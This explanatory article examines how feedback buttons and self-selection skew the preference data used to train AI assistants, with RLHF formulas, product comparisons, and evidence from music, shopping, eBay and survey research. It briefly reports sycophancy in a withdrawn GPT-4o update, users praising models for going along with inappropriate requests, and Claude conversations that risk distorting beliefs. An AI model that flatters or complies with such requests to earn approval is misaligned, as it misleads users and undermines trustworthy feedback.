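# How asymmetric feedback interfaces skew the preference data used to train assistants

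## How a click on a feedback button becomes training data

Most AI assistants show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. Companies use the clicks to improve their products, and several also use the rated conversations to train later models. Preference data is the record of which answers people liked, disliked or preferred. A model trained on this data picks up its gaps and biases, some of which come from the buttons themselves. An asymmetric feedback interface treats positive and negative ratings differently. Often it asks the user for a reason only after a negative rating.

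Suppose a user asks an assistant when a museum opens and gets the wrong day. She clicks thumbs-down, and a form opens over the conversation with a list of possible problems, a text box and a Submit button. She may well close it without submitting, because she only wanted the opening hours. Another user asks the same assistant to shorten an email, likes the result and clicks thumbs-up. No form opens, and he goes back to his email. If the first user closes her form and the product discards unfinished ratings, the company has a record of one satisfied user and no dissatisfied one. If the product stores the first click, the company has both ratings. Either way, it gets no rating from a third user, who got an equally poor answer and typed the question again without clicking either button.

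### From judgements to a trained assistant

Developers usually use human judgements to shape an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has already been trained on written examples to follow instructions. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and people judge them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to take a prompt and an answer and predict people's judgement as a single number. Finally, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

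In that last step, a reward model judges the answers in place of people. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, attributes the use of such models to the prohibitive cost of collecting a human judgement for every answer. A reward model scores far more answers than people judged, so a slant in the original judgements can influence all of those scores.

How the reward model learns depends on what people did. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one kind on comparisons and another on ratings. For a comparison, an annotator sees two answers to a prompt *x* and prefers one, *y*ₐ, to the other, *y*ᵦ. Training then adjusts the reward model *g* to make this quantity small:

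−log σ( *g*(*x*, *y*ₐ) − *g*(*x*, *y*ᵦ) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the model learns to rank answers but not to measure their absolute quality.

For a rating, the annotator sees one answer and places it on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled that rating to a number *a*′ between 0 and 1 and trained a reward model *f* to make a different quantity small:

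( σ( *f*(*x*, *y*) ) − *a*′ )²

A thumbs rating fits this second formula easily, with *a*′ equal to 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down. An answer that nobody rated adds no term to the sum, whether users liked it or gave up on it.

Bansal and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning step with a simpler method, best-of-*n*, in which the base model generated *n* answers and the system returned the one with the highest score. Developers can also do without a reward model by keeping only the answers that people marked as good and training the assistant to reproduce them, as *Bridging the Gap* describes. With this method, a thumbs-down has the same effect as a missing rating, because both keep the answer out of the training set.

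### Comparisons, ratings and traces

In the textbook version of RLHF, paid annotators compare pairs of answers. They may be careless or share a bias, but the developer chooses which pairs they see and gets a judgment on each one. A user with a thumb button sees one answer, is not paid and has no duty to respond, so the user decides which answers get feedback.

Comparisons and ratings can differ even when everybody responds. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement on the same pairs of answers, converted the ratings into a ranking and checked whether it matched the comparisons. The two differed on 58% of 500 comparisons by human annotators and on 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo, a language model also used as a judge.

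The inconsistency is less serious than those numbers suggest. If an annotator gave two answers the same rating and then preferred one of them in the comparison, the researchers counted a disagreement. Annotators also tended to see the answers in inconsistent pairs as close in quality. And people do not agree with each other much more than this. On comparisons, a fourth annotator matched the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit where one side had called a tie. But part of the gap does seem to come from whether annotators were asked to rate or compare. They gave higher ratings to denser answers but favoured accuracy when they had two answers side by side.

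The choice of question also affected which trained system looked better. When people compared answers directly, the system trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over the base model and the system trained on ratings gained 5.3. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively, so the ratings system came out ahead. Both systems learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements because the human set was too small for training, so the results are evidence about feedback formats in general and only weak evidence about ordinary users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is even coarser than a seven-point rating, because it gives no order between two answers that both received a thumbs-up.

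Some products do ask users to compare responses. In Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, users occasionally see two responses to their prompt and choose one, and Google's *Feedback* states that the company records both responses and the choice. ChatGPT has shown its users a similar screen. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes the screen's question as "Which response do you prefer?", and the user who posted it reports deleting the chat whenever the question appears. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but it does show that replacing thumbs with comparisons does not eliminate refusals to give feedback.

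Users also give implicit feedback without rating anything, such as when they rephrase a question, abandon the conversation, or tell the assistant it got something wrong. This feedback is attractive because it appears in far more conversations than ratings do. In research on the web version of its Copilot assistant, Microsoft found that satisfied users often praised an answer explicitly, while users who encountered mistakes voiced frustration or changed the subject. Its researchers had a language model extract such patterns from conversations, condense them into a scoring guide, and use the guide to estimate each user's satisfaction.

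They tested the method on conversations in which the user had also clicked a thumb. It scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure of classification accuracy (weighted F1), compared with 74.1 for GPT-4 without the scoring guide and 17.8 for an open-source reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Microsoft attributed the reward model's low score to its training on the opinions of outside judges, who may want something different from the person in the conversation. That is a fair argument for listening to users. But because the thumbs served as the answer key, the test shows only that the method works for people who click. It doesn't show whether silent users express satisfaction in the same way, and a developer would most want the estimate for those users.

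### The buttons in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot

The table compares the main consumer and office assistants as of 2026. Its information comes from the companies' help pages, except for the content of Claude's forms, which comes from two walkthroughs by Guideflow, a maker of software tutorials: *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai* and *How to give positive feedback on a response in Claude.ai*.

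| Assistant | After a thumbs-up | After a thumbs-down | Does the first click count if the user abandons the form? | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Undocumented | Menu of issues, then further prompts | Undocumented | May train models on the whole conversation |
| Claude | Comment box | Menu of issues and comment box | Undocumented | May train models on the whole conversation |
| Gemini | Optional reason and comment | Optional reason and comment | Undocumented | Improving Google's products and machine-learning technologies |
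| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | Pane asking what the user liked | Pane asking what went wrong | Yes, but only the thumb | Improving Copilot |

For ChatGPT, the asymmetry is clearest in OpenAI's help articles. OpenAI tells users who want to report content to click the thumbs-down button, choose from a menu headed "Select an issue", and follow further prompts. Its articles on reporting and on training data describe no equivalent steps after a thumbs-up, though such steps may exist.

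OpenAI is much more explicit about what a rating permits. Users can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they click either thumb, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around the rated answer, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. For users who have opted out, the only ordinary chats open to training are therefore the ones they chose to rate. Users who know this and care about privacy have a reason not to click either button.

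The word "may" in these policies permits companies to train on a conversation, but doesn't show that they do. There is firmer evidence for ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o because the model had become too flattering. In a post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company confirmed that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to shape its models' behaviour. It gave no figure for how much those signals count relative to other data.

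OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* mentions only a thumbs-down button in the API Playground, the company's tool for developers. If the article is complete, the Playground has no button for positive feedback. The thumbs-down button appears once an organisation has switched feedback on, and it lets the user send the conversation so far.

Claude's widget is closer to symmetrical. Both thumbs open a dialogue with a text field and a Submit button, but the Guideflow walkthrough for negative feedback adds a menu for the type of issue. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when someone with a consumer account submits a rating, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's ID and may use it to train models. The article does not specify whether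 clicking a thumb is enough or the user must also press Submit, so it is unclear whether Anthropic stores the conversation when a user closes the dialogue without submitting. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data by default, but *Is my data used for training?* makes an exception for conversations on which users send feedback.

Gemini's buttons are labeled "Good response" and "Bad response". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* gives the same procedure for both. Users click a button and can then pick a reason, add a comment or attach files. They need to press Submit only if they add something, which suggests that a click counts on its own, though Google does not say so. Submitted feedback includes the conversation. Trained reviewers read it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

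Gemini's feedback form may be even-handed, but Google presents it as a way to report inaccurate or unsafe responses, and its example of a useful reason is "Offensive / Unsafe". School users, and work users on the paid Gemini Advanced plan, never reach the optional questions and cannot add comments or attachments. Google Cloud's customer console works differently, offering to collect the user's prompt and the answer after a thumbs-down but describing no such offer after a thumbs-up.

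Copilot in Microsoft 365 has the best-documented widget of the four. Clicking either thumb opens a pane. Microsoft collects only the choice of thumb until the user presses Submit, which also sends the prompt and Copilot's response. The user can agree to include related files and logs. If the user abandons the pane, Microsoft receives a rating with no text attached. It can count that rating in a satisfaction figure, but it can't use it to teach a reward model which answer the user disliked unless it matches the rating to other records.

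For the version of the consumer Copilot app available since August 2026, Microsoft states that it does not use feedback to train the foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath the product. It may still use the feedback to improve Copilot in other ways. The other companies' articles do not make this distinction. The thumbs in Copilot and ChatGPT look alike to the user, but the companies can use the feedback differently.

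Administrators can also remove the buttons for a whole workplace. Microsoft lets IT departments do this, and Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a similar setting for account owners. When an employer turns ratings off, the data excludes all of its employees, whether or not they are satisfied.

### Guidelines that prescribe the asymmetry

Companies often deliberately choose to open a form only after a thumbs-down, and some have written this into their design rules. Cloudscape, Amazon Web Services' design system, is a set of ready-made interface parts with instructions for using them. Its *Generative AI feedback* guidelines say that a click on thumbs-up fills in the icon and displays a short confirmation message. A click on thumbs-down does the same and also opens a dismissible dialogue with a question, a set of options and an optional text field.

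The motive is probably that developers want to know why an answer failed, while a good answer needs no repair. Cloudscape states that the feedback helps product teams and does not directly help the user. It therefore advises designers to ask few questions, because a long list can lead people to abandon the form or avoid giving feedback at all. The guideline offers no data for this, but it shows that the designers who recommend the form expect to lose some ratings by using it.

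SAP's *Feedback* sets out the rules for Joule, the assistant in the German company's business software. One tap on thumbs-up submits a positive rating. A tap on thumbs-down opens a panel with a list of categories, a text field and a Submit button. The default category is "Not specified", so a user can send a negative rating with two taps. If the user closes the panel or taps outside it, Joule does not submit the rating, but it keeps any text or category entered in case the user reopens the panel.

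If the museum visitor from the beginning clicks thumbs-down in Copilot for Microsoft 365 and closes the pane without finishing the form, Microsoft receives a negative rating. SAP receives nothing if she does the same in Joule, even though her opinion of the answer and her patience with forms are the same. Comparing the two assistants by their share of negative ratings would therefore partly measure how each product treats unfinished forms.

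Finished products may depart from design guidelines, but at least one follows them. ServiceNow's *Provide feedback on Now Assist Multi-Content Response Genius Result answers*, the manual for an AI search feature in office software, tells users to choose an explanation if they gave negative feedback. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a public research chatbot released in 2022, also asked for a reason after a thumbs-down. Of the four large assistants, Gemini and Copilot ask for an explanation after both positive and negative ratings, Claude asks for slightly more after a negative one, and what ChatGPT asks after a positive one is undocumented.

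### Three asymmetries and four quantities

Users may be more likely to give positive ratings than negative ones, or the reverse, because gratitude and annoyance may not be equally strong motives to click. This imbalance can arise even with a symmetrical widget, because it comes from the users.

Joule's interface requires one tap for a positive rating but at least two for a negative one, with a panel to look through in between. The extra work probably discourages some dissatisfied users, but the layout alone does not show how many. A few may welcome the panel because it gives them somewhere to complain.

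The ratings that developers do receive can also differ in how much information they contain. A completed thumbs-down form may include a category and a sentence of explanation, while a bare thumbs-up shows only that the user liked something about the answer, which might have been its accuracy, tone or speed. The form makes a thumbs-down more informative but also more tiresome to give.

Four quantities help distinguish these effects. True approval, *q*, is the share of all answers, rated or not, that satisfied users. A company would like to know *q* but cannot get it directly from its records. The response rate *r*_up is the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and *r*_down is the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. If a product discards unfinished ratings, a click counts only once the user submits the rating. The response ratio κ (kappa) is *r*_down divided by *r*_up,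 or how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to rate an answer as a satisfied one. When κ is 1, the recorded ratings have, on average, the same mix as users' real opinions. When κ is above 1, the ratings make the assistant look worse than users find it, and when κ is below 1, they make it look better.

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfied the user, so *q* is 80%. If 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users click, κ is 4. The company receives eight thumbs-up and eight thumbs-down, and its dashboard shows 50% approval. Now suppose the company adds a form after the thumbs-down, discards unfinished ratings, and loses three quarters of the negative ones. *r*_down falls to 1%, κ falls to 1, and the dashboard shows eight positive ratings and two negative, or 80% approval. This is correct only because the form offsets dissatisfied users' greater tendency to click.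 If κ had been 1 before the change, the same form would have left eight thumbs-up and an average of 0.5 thumbs-down, or about 94% approval. The company could not tell from the dashboard alone whether the form had corrected the approval rate or inflated it.

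## Which answers get rated at all

Most answers never get a rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google's programming environment. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%, in only 120 conversations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for other commercial systems built on language models.

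Rating only a small share of replies does little harm by itself. If Google had picked 200 replies at random and got an honest opinion on each, it could have estimated approval to within about seven percentage points. But the developers chose which replies to rate, and they had no reason to choose at random.

### Ratings that go missing for a reason

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies the standard definitions to song ratings, and they also work for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Simplifying slightly, let *X* be all the ratings users would give if they rated everything, and let *R* record which of those ratings exist.

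Ratings are missing completely at random when P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R*), meaning that users' opinions do not affect which ratings exist. A bug that hid the buttons from every tenth user would cause this. Ratings are missing at random, a weaker condition, when P(*R* | *X*) = P(*R* | *X*_obs), where *X*_obs is the part of the data the analyst can see. Otherwise they are missing not at random, which usually means that the chance of a rating being absent depends on what the rating would have been.

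When only the weaker condition holds, a company can still correct its approval figure. Suppose an assistant writes 9,000 emails and fixes 1,000 pieces of code. Users are satisfied with 90% of the emails and 50% of the code, so true approval is 86%. They rate 1% of the emails and 9% of the code, and within each task satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. The company receives 81 thumbs-up and 9 thumbs-down for emails, plus 45 of each for code, so its dashboard shows 70% approval. Since the logs show which task each user was doing, the company can calculate approval for each task separately, weight the two figures by the number of answers, and recover the true figure of 86%.

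Logs omit the opinions of users who never clicked. If dissatisfied programmers are more likely to click than satisfied ones, the approval figure for code is too low, and weighting it correctly doesn't fix the error.

Both problems can occur together. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a disclosure, co-written by Morandi, about a deployed system in which some kinds of interaction drew feedback more than 28 times as often as others. They also ran a simulation on about 10,000 AI-written answers that GPT-4 had scored, of which 62.5% counted as good. When simulated users' likelihood of rating an answer depended on its topic but not its quality, the raw approval figure was off by only 2.5 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, the raw approval figure was 26%. The simulation can't show how real users behave, since its designers chose the response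 rates, but it does show how much more selection by satisfaction can distort the approval figure than selection by topic.

### From true approval to the dashboard

The size of the distortion follows from the quantities already defined: true approval *q* and the response rates *r*_up and *r*_down. Out of *N* answers, *Nq* satisfied the user, and a fraction *r*_up of those users click thumbs-up. The company therefore expects *N·q·r*_up positive ratings. By the same reasoning it expects *N*·(1−*q*)·*r*_down negative ones. Dividing the positive ratings by the total cancels *N* and gives the observed positive share, *p*:

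*p* = *q·r*_up / ( *q·r*_up + (1−*q*)·*r*_down )

The formula assumes that users click the thumb they mean. It would need more terms if some gave a false rating to avoid filling out a form, which survey researchers call motivated misreporting.

Dividing the top and bottom by *r*_up leaves only true approval and the response ratio κ:

*p* = *q* / ( *q* + (1−*q*)·κ )

So the overall level of clicking drops out. A company that persuades every user to click twice as often will collect twice as many ratings with exactly the same slant. The relationship is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of positive to negative:

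*p* / (1−*p*) = (1/κ) · *q* / (1−*q*)

The observed odds are the true odds divided by κ.

Take 1,000 answers with true approval of 80%, and suppose that 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users click. The company gets 16 thumbs-up (2% of 800) and 12 thumbs-down (6% of 200). Sixteen out of 28 is 57%, so an assistant that satisfied four users in five appears to satisfy little more than half. But the same 28 clicks are also what the company would expect from two quite different assistants:

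| True approval (*q*) | *r*_up | *r*_down | κ | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 6% | 3 | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| 57% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1 | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| 40% | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 16 | 12 | 57% |

The assistant in the last row fails most of its users, but its satisfied users are twice as likely to click, perhaps out of gratitude. The counts don't distinguish this assistant from the one in the first row.

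Other approval rates also fit the counts. If all 972 silent users were dissatisfied, true approval would be 1.6%, and if all of them were satisfied, it would be 98.8%. Every value in between is possible for some pair of response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the problem as "Two equations in three unknowns" because the number of ratings and the share of positive ones are known, while *q*, *r*_up and *r*_down are not. Collecting more clicks would make the 57% more precise but leave *q* as uncertain as before. The company needs other information, such as a random sample of users who all answer, or a defensible estimate of κ. Statistical corrections, including inverse-probability weighting and Bayesian models, also depend on such information.

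In the disclosure that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, the correction raised approval from 34% in the raw ratings to 83%. If one response ratio applied to the whole system, the formula would give a κ of about 9.5. But the 83% is a model's estimate, and nobody asked the users who left no rating.

Many companies care less about the level of approval than about whether a new version improves on the old one. Ratings are more useful for this comparison, provided κ stays the same. With κ at 3, a rise in true approval from 80% to 85% moves the dashboard from 57% to 65%, which is too large a change but in the right direction. Suppose instead that true approval stays at 80% while κ falls from 3 to 2, because the new version's friendlier tone makes annoyed users less inclined to complain. The dashboard then rises from 57% to 67%, more than it did when approval improved.

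### Songs that listeners chose to rate

To measure selection directly, researchers need both volunteered ratings and ratings of randomly chosen items, preferably from the same people. Yahoo! Music collected both. Its internet radio service, LaunchCast, let listeners rate the current song on a five-point scale and used those ratings to decide what to play. In August and September 2006, researchers invited listeners to a separate study, where each person used the same scale to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The study provided a thirty-second clip of each song. The main analysis covered 5,400 people who had already rated at least ten songs from the set in normal use.

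Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for songs listeners had chosen to rate. People might be harsher in a survey, so Marlin and colleagues looked at about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song both in the survey and by choice. The two ratings agreed well, which suggests that the difference came mostly from which songs got rated.

The researchers then estimated how likely listeners were to rate a song, given how many stars they would give it. For each star value, they took the share of all songs, rated or not, that had a volunteered rating of that value, and divided it by the value's share among the random songs. The estimated chance was 22.5% for a song the listener would give five stars, 6.3% for four, 2.7% for three, 1.1% for two and 1.4% for one. Listeners were about 16 times as likely to rate a song they loved as one they hated.

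That ratio reflects which songs people heard as well as how willing they were to click, because listeners could normally rate a song only if their station played it, and they steered their stations towards music they liked. When asked how often they rated songs, 94% answered "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. If those answers are even roughly right, one-star ratings were scarce mainly because people seldom heard songs they hated, and listeners were more likely to rate songs they felt strongly about, whether they loved or hated them. Self-reports of habits are not very reliable, though, and everyone in the sample already rated songs regularly enough to qualify.

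The researchers acknowledge that the gap between chosen and random songs doesn't prove that ratings were missing not at random. A station that picked songs using only a listener's recorded ratings, which an analyst can see, would also produce a gap. The survey is stronger evidence, since about 65% of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

When a model trained on the volunteered ratings ignored the selection, its predictions of the random ratings were off by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 for a model that included the estimated chances above. Making the first model more complex improved its fit to the volunteered ratings but made its predictions for random songs slightly worse.

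### Reviews with a missing middle

Product reviews in online shops show a related pattern, often a J-shaped distribution with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings, and even fewer in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. Among products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for 90%. The pattern was not limited to Amazon in 2005. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, assembled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, and Columbia Business School summarises their finding as many extreme reviews, most of them positive.

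To test whether customers really love or hate most of what they buy, Hu and colleagues gave one randomly chosen music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to review it on a website that resembled Amazon's. The 60 students who did so mostly gave middling ratings, with 3% giving five stars and 7% giving one. On Amazon, almost half of the reviews of the same CD gave five stars and 17% gave one. The average rating was 3.12 stars among the students and 3.54 on Amazon.

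The researchers attribute the difference to two kinds of selection. People who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, so they don't review it, which raises the average. Among buyers, those with strong feelings are more willing to write a review, which leaves fewer moderate ratings. Consistent with the second explanation, the students who were more passionate about their rating said they would be more willing to post it on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

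The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the students, unlike Amazon's reviewers, had neither bought the CD nor chosen to review it. People given an album by a researcher may also have milder opinions of it than people who paid for it. The experiment covered only one CD and one group of students. It is good evidence that volunteered reviews can differ greatly from the reviews everyone would give, but it is weaker evidence about why they differ.

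A thumbs widget has no neutral option, so a lukewarm user must choose up or down or leave no rating. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) gives a feedback button as an example of a channel that satisfied and dissatisfied users will use more than neutral ones, though it does not measure the effect. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, κ can still be close to 1 and the approval figure roughly right. But the ratings will mostly cover very good and very bad answers, with few of the ordinary ones that make up most of an assistant's work.

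### What silence meant on eBay

A single value for *r*_down does not distinguish a user who is slightly let down from one who is furious. Dellarocas and Wood (2006) show how much this can matter in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, an analysis of 51,062 rare-coin auctions on eBay in 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of the auctions, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Dellarocas and Wood tried to work out what the silent buyers thought.

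Dellarocas and Wood could try to estimate how satisfied eBay's silent traders were because eBay let both sides rate a deal. The buyer and the seller could each leave positive, neutral, negative or no feedback, which makes 16 combinations. The researchers assumed that traders either reported truthfully or stayed silent, so feedback from both sides would show how both felt. Feedback from only one side would still give some evidence about the other, because trouble for one trader often means trouble for both. They then looked for the satisfaction and response rates that made the observed frequencies of all 16 combinations most likely.

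Some of the pattern is visible in the raw counts. When the seller left positive feedback, 26% of buyers stayed silent, and when the seller left negative feedback, about 70% did. Silence was more common where something had gone wrong. (Four in five of the sellers' negative comments concerned buyers who never paid, so in those cases the buyer may have had nothing to complain about.)

In the basic model, 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, 17.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 1.1% were very dissatisfied. An estimated 82% of the satisfied buyers left feedback, compared with 41% of the very dissatisfied and only about 2% of the mildly dissatisfied. Averaged over all dissatisfied buyers, *r*_down is about 4%, which makes κ about 0.05. With these values, the formula for the observed share gives 99% positive feedback, the same as on the site, even though nearly one buyer in five was dissatisfied.

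A more elaborate version of the model, which used the timing of feedback, lowered the estimate of satisfaction to 78.9%. It raised the estimated response rate of very dissatisfied buyers to 79% when the seller had not yet posted feedback. Neither version can estimate very dissatisfied buyers' response rate precisely, because there were so few of them. But in both versions, almost all mildly dissatisfied buyers left no feedback.

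Fear of retaliation seems to explain part of the silence. Sellers could answer a bad rating with a bad rating, but they could rate each deal only once. After a seller had posted positive feedback and could no longer retaliate, very dissatisfied buyers became about two and a half times as likely to complain at any given moment. Mildly dissatisfied buyers became less likely to complain, as if returning a favour. Later eBay data also suggests that negative ratings undercount problem transactions. Of 44 million US transactions in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback while 1% led to a formal dispute, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014).

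An assistant doesn't rate its users, so they have no retaliation to fear. For the same reason, a developer cannot copy Dellarocas and Wood's method, which needs a second party's account of each exchange. But mild disappointment may go mostly unreported in both settings. A user who gets a slightly wrong summary may fix it by hand without rating it, just as a buyer may leave no feedback on a coin that was a little more worn than the photograph suggested.

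None of these biases requires an asymmetric interface. LaunchCast and Amazon took good and bad ratings on the same five-point scale, and self-selection still biased the ratings. The direction of the bias also varied. On eBay, satisfied people were far more likely to respond, while Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users of assistants are a few times more likely to click.

### Who clicks in an assistant

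There is less evidence about the people who rate assistants than about shoppers and music fans. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) describes user research on these feedback mechanisms as "scarce". Who gives the ratings matters because people want different things from an assistant, and if one kind of user gives most of them, the others have little influence on the trained assistant. The same paper cites a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, covering more than 8,000 conversations with 21 models, as evidence that individual differences are large enough to justify training assistants for individual tastes.

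The Cider Chat study offers some clues about what the missing ratings might contain. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message developers sent after a reply from the assistant. The model labelled about 7% of all messages negative, 1% positive and most of the rest neutral, so developers who expressed a feeling were far more likely to be complaining than giving praise. In a check on 50 messages from each category, the model's label matched human judgement 75% of the time.

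That ratio can't be read as κ, because the developers may have been dissatisfied more often, which would have the same effect on it. Typing a complaint also has a practical benefit, since the assistant can respond with a better attempt. Clicking thumbs-down usually lacks that benefit, and praise gets the developer nothing. A third of the conversations consisted of a single message, so they had no later message to analyse. Presumably some of those developers got what they needed at once and others gave up.

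Negative conversations were also longer, at about ten turns compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Each reply has its own pair of buttons, so a struggling developer gets more chances to click than one whose problem is solved immediately. An approval rate per answer therefore gives the struggling developer more weight than an approval rate per person would.

Over a longer period the effect may reverse. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the tool in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and people abandon tools for many reasons besides frustration. But people who leave stop rating answers, so if the least satisfied users keep leaving, approval among the rest will rise even if the assistant stays the same.

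The subject of a conversation also affects who gives feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined comments that users typed in WildChat and LMSYS, two large public collections of chatbot conversations. Positive comments were rare, and positive and negative feedback were both more common in later turns. In LMSYS, the prompts that drew feedback were slightly lower in quality than randomly chosen ones. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise had the highest average quality. The researchers read the conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests, and that many of the prompts were attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. These are typed comments, not thumbs ratings, but they show that people who give positive feedback may be pleased with behavior the developer doesn't want to encourage.

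A study of ChatGPT usage, quoted in National Review, found that messages asking for information or advice got better direct feedback than messages asking it to carry out a task. A classifier that estimated satisfaction from the conversations found the same gap, which makes it more likely that the gap reflects a difference in satisfaction and not just in users' clicking habits.

Anthropic's data on Claude has the same ambiguity. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or leading them to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the assistant. In the thumbs data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Users may have liked those conversations more. By the formula for *p*, the share would also rise if people who felt validated in an intimate conversation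 were unusually likely to click, or if people who felt uneasy about one tended to close the window without rating it.

Sharma and colleagues caution that users choose whether to rate a conversation, and that very good and very bad interactions may both be over-represented in the feedback data. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of risky conversations in that data appeared to rise, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the models. Among the other explanations they give is that the mix of users who send feedback may have changed.

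## What follow-up questions do to negative ratings

Self-selection skews ratings even when the widget treats every rating alike. A form that opens only after a thumbs-down can skew them further, because it makes dissatisfaction more work to report than satisfaction. Survey researchers have run experiments on a similar arrangement, the filter question, whose answer decides whether further questions follow. For example, respondents who answer yes to "Have you ever held a full-time job?" then have to give the job's start and end dates, weekly hours and industry, while those who answer no go straight to the next topic.

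A user who gives a bad answer a thumbs-down gets a menu of issues and a comment box, which a user who doesn't report it never sees. Some surveys have the same structure, with a yes leading to follow-up questions. Some respondents notice this and start saying no when the truth is yes. This is motivated misreporting, which Eckman defines in *Motivated Misreporting* as giving incorrect answers to shorten the interview.

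### Learning to say no

Researchers detect motivated misreporting by asking the same questions in two orders. In the interleafed format, follow-ups come right after each filter question, so a respondent who mentions a full-time job has to describe it before being asked about part-time work. In the grouped format, she answers all the filter questions before describing any job. Only respondents in the interleafed format learn that a yes leads to more questions while they still have filter questions left, so they can start saying no to avoid them. If researchers assign people to the formats at random, the two groups should be similar on average, so a shortage of yeses in the interleafed group must come from the format.

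*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach, Eckman and Daikeler, 2020) compared the formats in four datasets. Most of the filter questions were about ordinary matters such as shopping, leisure and work.

| Survey | Respondents | Filter questions | Follow-ups per yes | Yes, grouped | Yes, interleafed | Share of yeses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch web panel, April 2012 | 3,767 | 13 | 2 | 42.9% | 36.6% | 15% |
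| Dutch web panel, May 2012 | 3,601 | 13 | 2 | 43.3% | 35.6% | 18% |
| US, face to face, 2013 | 304 | 16 | Up to 6 | 49.5% | 46.2% | 7% |
| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 18 | 4 | 42.4% | 37.9% | 11% |

The gap is about one filter question per person. In the American survey it was about half a question, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bach and colleagues suggest that people may answer more honestly with an interviewer in the room. Assistant users have no interviewer, so the Dutch web panel is probably the closest comparison.

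The gap alone doesn't show why people said yes less often, or which format is more accurate. Earlier experiments had asked about mental health, so respondents may have been avoiding an embarrassing subject rather than a long interview. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) used mainly nonsensitive topics and generally still found a gap. The gap grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were more difficult. Both results are consistent with respondents learning during the interview that a yes leads to more questions, and saying no to avoid them.

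Acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes to yes/no questions, could also produce the gap. A long run of filter questions might lead people to agree with everything. The grouped format would then collect too many yeses, and the interleafed format might be about right. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing which answers are true, so *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) linked the answers from the German telephone survey to administrative records. The grouped format gave more accurate answers, which strongly supports motivated misreporting and gives less support to acquiescence.

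Checks against records have given mixed results. Kreuter and colleagues could also verify some of their respondents' answers, and were surprised to find the grouped format no more accurate. Eckman and colleagues themselves found that the underreporting doesn't always occur.

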